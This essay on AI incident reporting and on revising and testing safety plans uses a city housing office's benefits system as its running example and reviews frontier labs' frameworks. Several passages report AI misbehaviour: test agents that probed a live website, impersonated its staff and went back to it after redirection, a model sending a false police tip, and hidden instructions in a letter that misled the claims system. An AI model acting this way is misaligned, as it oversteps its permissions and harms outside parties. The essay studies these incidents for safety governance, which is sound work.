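A candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that it may state exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. A lawyer may therefore advise waiting until the facts are certain, or saying as little as the law permits. Matias and Zhang believe the RAISE Act already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting.

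Companies may face less legal risk than they fear under the main US hacking law. Fischer and Presta explain that the law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Companies could still face claims for negligence or breach of contract.

Supporters of wider reporting respond by proposing a safe harbour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back in stages for as long as they take part in good faith.

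A broad safe harbour could leave victims without compensation. To avoid this, lawmakers could stop a plaintiff from using the report itself as evidence, but keep the company liable for any harm the plaintiff can prove in other ways. They could also withdraw the protection from a company that reported late or hid something. That seems a fair exchange, but GovAI recommends only a pilot, and nobody yet knows how much more candid the protection would make reports.

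The second objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, would have AI providers write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deployment, then notify the government within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened a claim in it. The short deadline would let an agency coordinate emergency containment. But new test results might weaken such claims every week, and officials could miss the reports of dangerous events.

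The number of reports depends heavily on what counts as one event. If 1,000 organisations each reported one near miss a month, and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 6,000 hours a year, or about four full-time staff. If each organisation instead reported every wrong decision, at the housing office's normal rate of 20 a day, the regulator would get five million reports a year. A near-miss rule is workable if it covers faults but not individual errors.

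Regulators can also combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, drawing on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues for tying cyber reporting duties to the public purposes they serve. An agency helping to contain an attack needs a few facts within hours, while one studying trends can wait a month for a fuller form.

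The third objection is that a detailed report can teach others how to repeat an attack. The developer should still report the incident, but it can limit who reads the details. It can give the authority a full account and publish a version that leaves out the method. It can also warn other laboratories about the flaw privately, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do with weaknesses such as jailbreaks. An organisation that an agent broke into needs more detail than the public version gives, so that it can find and fix the vulnerability in its own systems.

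Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This is partly unfair, since coordination with affected parties comes first among the reporting practices. But the practices are voluntary, so an affected company can't count on hearing quickly or getting the logs it needs.

The housing office could be in that position itself. A developer's test agent might reach the city's website and submit 50 invented rent-support claims, much as Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. The office should publish an address for warnings about such incidents and ensure that messages reach the duty officer. It should also ask the developer for the time of each submission, the text the agent entered and the accounts it used, so that staff can remove the false claims without delaying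 real ones.

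## Revising the plan quickly without weakening it

The housing office learned from the faulty update that its tests used old payslips, that nobody was counting refusals of people with two jobs, and that the duty officer had to wait a day for a manager. The office should fix all three problems before the supplier's next update, which could come within weeks. But if staff can change the plan in an afternoon, they can also drop a safeguard that quickly, perhaps because it slows them down in a busy week. The office therefore needs rules on who may make which changes and how much of the plan staff must recheck after each one.

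### Events that reopen the plan

An annual review can't keep up with a model that changes four times a year or more. The plan should also list the events that send staff back to it, with the part to reopen and a deadline:

| Event | What staff reopen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An incident or near miss | The register entry, its safeguards and the playbook | Urgent fixes the same day, the rest after the review |
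| A supplier's update | Every part that depends on the model | Before the update goes live |
| A new use or a new group of claimants | The review level, then whatever that level requires | Before the new use begins |
| A new law or official guidance | Notification duties, letters and contracts | Before the law applies |
| A review date passes | The entry with that date | The same day |
| An owner leaves or falls ill | Names, deputies and system permissions | The same day |

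Near misses are the easiest to skip because they did no harm. If the office's test catches a bad update, staff can fairly conclude that the test works. But the supplier's checks let the update through, so staff should probably raise the likelihood of a bad update in the risk register.

The plan needs to state what happens if a decision is overdue. The director of housing accepted ten uncorrected errors a day for only three months, but if nobody acts when that period ends, the office has in effect accepted them indefinitely. The plan could instead require caseworkers to check every refusal from the next morning until the director decides. These checks would take 25 hours of staff time a day, which gives the director a strong reason to decide on time.

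### From a finding to a dated change

A post-incident review produces a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. CoSAI recommends holding it within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. People from all the teams involved should attend and look for weaknesses in tools, processes and training instead of someone to blame.

For the payslip fault, a review two weeks after resolution could be very late. The supplier may need three weeks to find the cause, and the repaired version must then run at full volume for five working days before the office lifts its hold on refusals. The review might happen six weeks after containment, by which time another update could have arrived and people would have forgotten what they knew on the Thursday. The office should hold a half-hour meeting on the day it contains the fault, make the urgent changes, and keep the full review for later.

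CoSAI also advises staff to document the timeline from detection to resolution, but for this kind of fault the timeline should start when the fault began. In the original example, the system wrongly refused 270 people, 180 of them before the charity rang. A timeline that began with the call would leave out two-thirds of the wrongful refusals, and nobody would ask why the office hadn't noticed sooner.

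The review then turns to causes. CoSAI lists design flaws, mistakes in setting up controls, operational failures and new attack techniques. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on aviation accident investigation, which looks for the conditions that made an unsafe act likely. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into problems in the system, problems in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understood its task. The payslip fault could have all three kinds of cause, since an update may have changed the model, an employer may have changed its payslip, and the model may have mistaken two jobs for one.

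The paper also points out that a draft of the EU's code of practice called for root cause analysis, but that the EU had not yet described how to do it. The analysis is harder for a housing office that rents its model, because the supplier may never explain the misreading. The office can still find out why its own test passed the update, why nobody saw the refusals rise, and why the decision took a day. Most of its changes will come from those answers, because they concern things it controls.

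CoSAI wants each action to have an owner and a deadline, and wants someone to track it until it is complete. The office should add a column for proof:

| Finding | Change | Owner | Due | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test claims had no recent payslips | Add 150 from the past month, and refresh them before every update | Digital services manager | 5 working days | The faulty version fails the new test |
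| Nobody counted refusals of people with two jobs | Count them daily, and hold refusals automatically at 50 | Claims manager | 10 working days | With Monday's log replayed, the hold starts the same day |
| The duty officer had to wait for a manager | Let the officer hold refusals alone | Director of housing | Same day | An officer does it in a trial while the manager is away |

The first proof is possible only because the duty officer asked the supplier to keep the faulty version. Without that version, staff could show that the new test passes good updates but not that it would have stopped the bad one. A finding such as "communication should improve" does not belong in the table, because nobody could tell when the work was finished.

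### Following one update through the plan

A full review of the claims system takes 80 hours. Repeating it for 12 updates a year would take 960 hours, or 60% of one reviewer's working year. Staff could instead do a limited re-review, checking only the parts of the plan that a change affects. If each one takes 12 hours, the annual total falls to 144 hours, and the office can keep up with the supplier's updates.

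Staff can revise the plan quickly only if they can find the parts a change affects. A spreadsheet is enough for this. Each safeguard gets a row listing the risk it treats, the test that shows it works, the playbook step that relies on it, and the assumptions about the system that it depends on. People tend to leave out the assumptions because they seem obvious at the time.

Say the supplier gives notice that a new component will read uploaded documents. Staff search the spreadsheet for everything that depends on reading documents:

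| Part of the plan | How it depends on the new component | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | The daily sampling rule assumes a 1% error rate | Rerun the 1,000 past claims, and recalculate the alarm if the rate has changed |
| Faulty updates | The component reads payslips | Test it on 150 recent ones from people with two jobs |
| Hidden instructions | The component also reads letters | Try it on the office's own test letters |
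| Automatic hold at 50 refusals | The component fills in the number of jobs | Compare that number with the payslips in 100 claims |
| Rollback step in the playbook | The supplier keeps the old version for only 30 days | Write the last possible date into the playbook |
| Refusal letters | They quote the model's reasons | The claims manager reads 20 of them |

The contact list, the duty officer's authority, the rule on large payments and the website tool don't depend on the component, so staff don't change them.

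The fourth row is easy to miss without the spreadsheet. The automatic hold relies on a number the model supplies, so it is not a separate safeguard against a bad update. If the new component records two jobs as one, the office's count of refusals among people with two jobs will fall while the real number rises, and the hold will never start.

The new assessment that the Government of Canada requires after a significant change works in a similar way. The updated questionnaire shows whether any new requirements apply, and the department may also have to update its privacy assessment, security assessment or legal advice.

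The main objection to limited re-reviews is that staff will miss links they never wrote down. If each re-review has a 10% chance of missing something important, the chance of at least one miss in 12 re-reviews is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). The office therefore still needs a full review once a year, and anyone who finds a missing link should add it that day.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each update raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, and staff compare it only with the version before. Each update looks harmless, but 12 of them raise the rate from 1% to 2.2%, or from 20 wrong decisions a day to 44. Staff should compare each update with the version that last had a full review. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update was a similar case, since each of its changes had looked helpful when tested alone.

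### Three routes for a change

Once staff know what a change affects, someone has to approve it. The office could offer three routes:

| Route | Suitable for | Who decides | Time | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved in advance** | Expected changes, such as routine updates | Whoever runs the agreed test | 1–2 days | Staff stretch the approval to cover something new |
| **Emergency change** | Urgent extra safeguards | One named person, until the expiry date | Minutes | The change lapses unnoticed, or becomes permanent by neglect |
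| **Full review** | New uses, weaker safeguards and anything unclear | Director of housing, after an outside reader's report | 2–6 weeks | People avoid it because it is slow |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides a good model for approving changes in advance. A company that sells an AI-enabled medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to it. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company may then make the changes in that plan without a new application.

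According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan has three parts. The company first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how it will manage data and retrain the model, and what results count as a pass. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The FDA advises companies to keep the number of changes small, and the company must be able to verify each one. The device must stay within its intended use. If a change fails the agreed test, the company can't release it under the plan, and altering the plan generally requires a new application.

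This arrangement is strong because the company chooses the pass mark before it knows the result. A team that sees a disappointing score two days before a launch will find reasons why the score doesn't matter, but a pass mark that an outside regulator has already authorised is much harder to dispute.

For a routine update to the claims system, the housing office could set a limit of 15 errors in the 1,000 past claims, with a separate limit for people with two jobs. An update that fails goes to full review. An update with the usual 1% error rate would fail by chance about one time in 20. One that doubled the rate would still pass about one time in six, so the daily sample has to continue.

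The office's plan would differ from the FDA's scheme in two important ways. A device company knows what it is changing, while the office may get only a line or two about an update from its supplier, so it has to define acceptable updates mainly by their results. The office would also be approving its own plan. To partly make up for that, it could ask someone outside the service to agree the limits and could publish them.

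An emergency change is for problems nobody foresaw. Suppose caseworkers find that the system often misreads handwritten payslips. The claims manager can send all claims that include them to caseworkers that afternoon, giving a written reason and setting the change to expire in ten working days. By then the director must confirm the change, replace it or let it expire.

The expiry date must not apply to containment during an open incident. If the hold on refusals lapsed automatically because somebody missed a reminder, the faulty system would start refusing people again. The hold should stay until the office has met its conditions for a restart.

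### May one person tighten the plan?

The claims manager's emergency change adds a safeguard. Many offices would want a simple rule that lets one named person tighten a safeguard but requires a full review to loosen or remove one.

Wrongly removing a check usually does more harm than adding an unnecessary one. If the claims manager needlessly sends 40 claims a day to caseworkers for two weeks, the office loses about 33 hours of work. If the manager wrongly removes a check, families can lose their rent support before anyone notices. The person who wants a check removed is also often the one whose queue it lengthens, so they shouldn't decide alone.

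The objections are stronger than they first appear, because safeguards pile up when tightening is easy and loosening is hard. Suppose staff add one rule a month and each rule sends 40 more claims a day to a caseworker. After a year, that adds 480 claims a day. At five minutes each, they take 40 hours to review, which is more than five caseworkers' time. Overloaded caseworkers approve claims without reading them, so the extra rules don't protect anyone. A cautious manager may also hesitate to add a useful check because it will be hard to remove.

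It isn't always clear which changes count as tightening. The security manager would see requiring a second document from everyone with two jobs as an extra safeguard because it would make fraud harder, but the advice charity would see it as a new barrier to valid claims.

The rule seems worth keeping, with some repairs. A change should count as tightening only if it limits what the system can do alone, or adds a check, without making it harder for claimants to obtain or contest support. Tightening by one person should expire unless the director confirms it, so that these changes don't pile up. The office should promise to decide within ten working days on any request to remove a single safeguard. If removing a useless check takes six months, staff will stop carrying it out, and the written plan will no longer match what they do.

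### How the AI laboratories amend their frameworks

The companies that build the most capable models face the same problem, but the stakes are much larger and fewer people can overrule them. Anthropic's (2026) public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy records how a safety plan changes under pressure. The first version took effect in September 2023 and lasted 13 months. Between February 24 and July 8, 2026, the company issued five versions, from 3.0 to 3.4.

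Some of these changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. That month it also revised the wording of a capability threshold because readers had found it ambiguous. Another change in the log loosened the policy, though Anthropic described it as "a minor revision". In May 2025, the company amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time.

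A missed deadline led to another change. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit and said the extra time had produced better tests. The next version of its policy extended the limit to six months. The extension may well have been right, since rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, but it also doubled how long a new ability could go unexamined. An organisation that relaxes a deadline just after missing it should expect people to ask whether it came up with its reason before or after the miss.

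Anthropic made the largest change to its policy in version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company had earlier committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

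Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewritten policy abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. They disagree partly about competition and partly about what a safety plan is for. If outsiders rely on the plan as a promise, a good reason for changing it doesn't fully make up for breaking it.

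Approval rules offer limited protection against weakening the plan. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. Version 3.0 also requires both the board and the Trust to approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on the argument that the model adds little to existing risk, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Everyone in these procedures belongs to the company or to a body it created.

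Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also stated in advance that it might loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Setting these conditions beforehand is better than inventing them under pressure, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

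Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 as an exploratory document that it expected to change significantly. It had revised the framework twice by September 2025.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to review their frameworks at least once a year and to describe what triggers an update. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require an outsider to approve the change, and the same rule applies whether the change strengthens or weakens safeguards. A company could therefore remove a safeguard up to 30 days before publishing its justification.

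Anthropic deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so an amendment to its Responsible Scaling Policy may not trigger the publication rule. To tell whether a laboratory's commitments have weakened, readers have to compare the old and new versions of all its documents. Anthropic's log links to marked-up comparisons for several versions. As of May 2026 it listed none for version 3.0, although a comparison would be most needed, and hardest to read, for that version.

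### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted stricter measures without waiting for a new version of its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Smaller-scale research would continue. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the measures.

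These measures resemble an emergency change at the housing office because the company's leaders acted quickly and chose more caution. They didn't need to amend the policy first, since version 3.1 already stated that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks fit.

The training delay has an approximate end date, but the pause on releases lasts until the filters are better. Someone therefore has to decide how much better is enough, preferably before commercial pressure builds. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time. Until then, Anthropic can probably drop them as easily as it adopted them, without an entry in the policy's log. The housing office can guard against this simply by recording every emergency change in the plan on the day it starts.

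The length of a measure is also a poor guide to its effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is only a model's forecast, and the group favours a much longer slowdown, but the housing office should likewise check how much its own safeguards achieve. A check that takes 25 hours of work a day and prevents one wrong refusal a week is a poor use of time, even though it looks impressive in the plan.

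### Where AI can help with a revision

AI tools can speed up the reading that a revision requires. CoSAI suggests using them to gather data for the first assessment of an incident, summarise evidence and draft reports. At the housing office, a model could search a month of refusals for ones like the charity's cases, or find every row of the spreadsheet that might depend on reading documents. Staff can check the results by opening the claims and rows it lists.

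The gain could be large even if the tool is mediocre. Suppose limited re-reviews miss something 10% of the time, and a model that searches separately finds half of what staff miss. The chance of at least one miss in 12 updates would then fall from 72% to 46%. The model should only be allowed to add items to the staff's list.

A recommendation to keep one safeguard and drop another can't be checked quickly, because it depends on how the office weighs a claimant's delay against a caseworker's time. The director should write the reasons for that choice rather than take them from a draft, however fluent.

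CoSAI also warns that attackers can target AI tools used in an investigation. The letter that fooled the claims system is part of the evidence, and a model summarizing it could follow the same hidden instructions. The office should run the tool in an isolated environment, without permission to change the plan, the logs or any claim.

### Cover for an absent owner

All of this depends on particular people being at work. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave several agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers that didn't exist, probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI, and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the live one twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three events that month and reports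 that the agents reached no private data.

Both organisations published accounts on November 13. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator required them to. Trajectory described its failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that companies running such tests should, at a minimum, get informed consent beforehand, actively monitor the test, and report fully afterwards. Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. He thinks each was more open because it knew the other would publish. The housing office and its supplier could copy that by each writing a timeline of the payslip fault before seeing the other's.

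The agents' return to the live site is a good reason to include the proof column in the office's table of findings. A repair can seem right and still fail the next time the system runs, so someone has to test it before work resumes.

Gaps like the one during the manager's leave are probably common. Suppose 12 people own entries in the housing office's register and each is away on 12% of working days, through holidays, training and illness. At least one owner will be away on 78% of days (1 − 0.88¹²). Illness often leaves no time for a handover, so a deputy can't rely on getting one.

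Each owner should therefore have a named deputy who already has the permissions the task needs and does it once a month while the owner is still there to answer questions. Daily work, such as reading the sample results, can pass to the deputy automatically. If the owner hasn't confirmed by 10 a.m. that someone has read the results, the system alerts the deputy. The deputy may hold refusals or add a check, but has no more power than the owner to remove a check.

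## Testing the plan and having outsiders review it

Having a deputy hold refusals once a month shows that the switch works and that at least two people can use it. The office needs a different kind of test to find out whether a duty officer would decide to use it on a Friday evening, with an unsure caller on the line and no manager within reach.

### Four kinds of test

CoSAI recommends two kinds of practice. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident. In a red/blue exercise, one group attacks a model through its prompts while another defends it. An office whose main worry is ordinary faults can choose from four tests:

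| Test | At the housing office | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tabletop exercise** | Six people work through an invented fault in a meeting room | Gaps in authority, wrong telephone numbers, two people who each think the other is in charge | Whether any switch works |
| **Technical drill** | Digital services restores an old version on a test copy | Whether one step works and how long it takes | Whether anyone would order the step in time |
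| **Full simulation** | Staff run the whole response on a test copy, with real calls to the supplier and caseworkers | Delays where one team hands over to another | How staff behave when they aren't expecting an incident |
| **Unannounced shutdown test** | The director orders a stop of the live system on an ordinary afternoon | Whether the office can really stop and restart it | Whether anyone would have noticed a fault |

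Technical drills are dull and easy to postpone, but they catch safeguards that are written into the plan and aren't running. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats. A monthly drill that sent a harmless test request through every route into the model should have exposed the gap within weeks. The housing office can test its automatic hold in a similar way, by feeding 50 invented refusals into a test copy and checking that the hold starts.

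A shutdown test on the live system affects real claimants, so it should be short. If the system decides its 2,000 claims evenly over an eight-hour day, a half-hour stop delays 125 of them, and the system can clear those the same afternoon. The director should warn the supplier, choose a day when little rent is due, and end the test if a real incident begins. The office should pass the technical drill before the live test, so that it finds problems beforehand, such as only the supplier having the password for restarting.

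### A two-hour exercise

In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-play sessions in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one that Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that other people are relying on to judge whether a video is genuine. The answer could have grave geopolitical consequences. This is a good scenario for AI because participants have to decide how far to trust a tool that still appears to work, rather than respond to a crash or an intruder.

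The housing office could write its own version in an afternoon. The six players are the duty officer, the deputy claims manager, the digital services manager, the security manager, the press officer and the director of housing. Someone from outside the service runs the exercise and plays the charity and the supplier, and another person keeps time. The players don't see the scenario beforehand, and they may use only the documents and telephones they would have in a real incident.

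| Minute | New information | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | It is 3 p.m. on a Friday, and the claims manager is on a flight | Every player has the current plan open by minute 5 |
| **10** | An advice charity rings about six refusals, all of people who work for one supermarket | The duty officer opens the playbook for wrongful refusals and asks for a log search by minute 15 |
| **15** | The log has 90 refusals of the supermarket's staff since Tuesday, when 30 would be normal | The officer grades the incident level 3 by minute 25 and holds refusals by minute 40 |
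| **45** | The supplier says by telephone that the model is normal and offers to install a new version tonight | Digital services copies the logs, asks the supplier to keep the present version, and declines the new one until the office has tested it |
| **60** | A caseworker finds another claimant's bank details in a refusal letter | Within ten minutes, someone writes down the time of discovery, the legal deadline and who will report it |
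| **75** | One refused family will lose its flat on Monday morning | Within ten minutes, the officer raises the incident to level 4, and the deputy claims manager orders an emergency payment and rings the landlord |
| **85** | A councillor wants the hold lifted, because caseworkers can check only half the refusals before Monday | The hold stays, and the deputy claims manager decides which refusals to check first |
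| **95** | Play stops and the players review what happened | By minute 120, every missed mark has an owner, a date and a way to prove the repair |

Participants should actually search the log at minute 15. If the log doesn't record claimants' employers, they can't do the search, and the office has found a fault in its plan. The person running the exercise then gives them the figures so that they can continue.

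The office shouldn't add the marks into a single score, because a team that met seven of the eight but never held refusals would score 88% while the harm continued. A team that misses that mark should fail the whole exercise.

### Measures worth keeping

Six measures cover most of what the office needs. The examples for the first four come from the payslip fault:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
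|---|---|---|
| **Time to detect** | From the first harm to the first warning that reaches anyone at the office | 3 working days |
| **Time to decide** | From that warning to an order to act | 1 working day |
| **Time to contain** | From the order until the harm stops spreading | Half a working day |
| **Time to revise** | From containment until the last changed safeguard passes its test | 10 working days |
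| **Corrective actions closed** | Actions finished with proof, divided by actions due | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| **Systems listed** | AI systems in the inventory, divided by all the AI systems in use | About 80% |

The office should record response times from exercises separately from those in real incidents, because people act faster when they know a test is coming.

The last measure is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many systems are missing from the inventory. The city can estimate the number with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the inventory lists 200 applications, and a separate search of purchase records finds 50, of which 40 are already listed. The inventory includes 80% of the applications found in the search, so the total is about 200 ÷ 0.8, or 250. That leaves about 50 unlisted, including the ten found in the search. The real figure is probably higher, because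 a free tool that nobody registered won't appear in purchase records either.

The median response time can hide a slow response that causes most of the harm. Suppose the office has ten faults in a year, each causing 60 wrong refusals per eight-hour working day. It stops nine of them an hour after the first warning, but the other takes five working days because the warning sat in an absent manager's inbox. The median is one hour. After the first warning, the nine faults stopped quickly cause about 68 wrong refusals between them, and the slow one causes 300, or 82% of the total. If the office cut that worst case to one day, the harm after warning would fall by almost two-thirds, but the median wouldn't change. With so few incidents, managers can read the whole list, starting with the longest response time.

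A low incident count can also be a bad sign, because faults may be going unnoticed. Suppose one office has ten faults a year and notices nine, while another has 30 and notices six. The second office reports fewer incidents but has 24 faults that nobody is dealing with, compared with one at the first. A count can also rise when nothing new has happened, as when Anthropic found in August that it had missed a case of unauthorised access from January.

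A manager can roughly estimate how many errors checkers miss by planting known mistakes in their sample. If the checkers catch 12 of 20 planted mistakes, they are probably catching about 60% of the real ones, so finding six real errors suggests there are about ten in total. The estimate is too low if real mistakes are subtler than planted ones.

### How many organisations test a shutdown

Many organisations may not know how long they would take to contain an AI incident. ISACA (2026), an association for professionals in fields such as IT audit, cybersecurity and privacy, found that 56% of those it polled did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident, while 32% believed it could do so within 60 minutes. Only 12% said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. IDM's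 *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% did not know whether a documented process existed.

Much of the confidence in that poll must be untested. Only 12% of respondents had a regularly tested process, so even if all of them were among the 32% who expected a halt within the hour, more than three-fifths of that confident group had no such process. Written policies are more common than regular testing. ISACA found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025.

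ISACA gave the sample as more than 3,400 people when it previewed the results, while Norton, vice chair of ISACA's board, puts it at more than 3,500 in *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* (2026). The respondents were people in ISACA's field who chose to answer, and a larger poll of the same kind would have the same bias. The margin of error for a result of 56%, about two percentage points with a sample this large, assumes that respondents were chosen at random.

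The poll also measured what individuals know rather than what their organisations can do. A privacy officer may not know how fast the engineers can stop a model. Several respondents may work for one company, and ISACA has an interest in finding a skills gap because it sells training and certificates in this field. ISACA published a similar finding for Europe, but it comes from the same poll and so isn't independent confirmation. The 56% is best read as a sign that ignorance is common among people who ought to know. The housing office can check its own staff by asking five of them, separately, who may hold refusals and how long it takes, then comparing their answers with the last drill.

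### Grading the laboratories' written plans

Outside reviewers can start with the documents an organisation publishes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

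The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score among the 12 on each criterion would get 54%, which the team called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

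The ceiling is more informative than the grades because it's harder to call a practice unrealistic when a competitor has already committed to it. A company can dismiss a low grade by saying that aviation had decades to develop its habits, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. The gap is widest in governance, and closing it doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

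Much of the trouble was vague wording. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The housing office would make the same mistake if its playbook said "the duty officer may hold refusals where appropriate". Instead, the playbook gives a number of overturned refusals and a time limit, which a reviewer can check.

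These grades measure only the documents. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and warn that companies may not do what they have committed to in writing. That matters especially for escalation procedures, which are also among the criteria. A framework can earn marks for stating whom staff must call, but only a drill can show whether that person answers. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark came largely from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. Several of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since.

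Separately from this study, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the changes were necessary for flexibility, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is a fair point, because nobody can predict the technology well. Stelling and colleagues also allow that discretion may be pragmatic, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the company has kept its commitments.

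### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A reviewer with access to internal material can do a more thorough review. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, in which it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This rating covers the chance that a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend would cause a catastrophe. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

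METR published its assessment of that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

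Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but without the underlying records they couldn't check how well it worked. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its comments led only to small clarifications.

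Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and might recognise that they are being evaluated more often than it believes. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it would give six METR staff nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

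The better access led to a sharper disagreement. Anthropic had set its warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at double the pace of progress before AI assistance. In August the company judged that its models hadn't reached it, though with less confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

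METR published a wider assessment the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and discloses in it that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could add to the risk. METR was free to state its main conclusions and list what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

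In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) doubts that it is, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Those ties haven't stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to do anything.

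METR concluded that the February edition of the risk report did not adequately support its claims about automated research, and by May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in response. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August edition.
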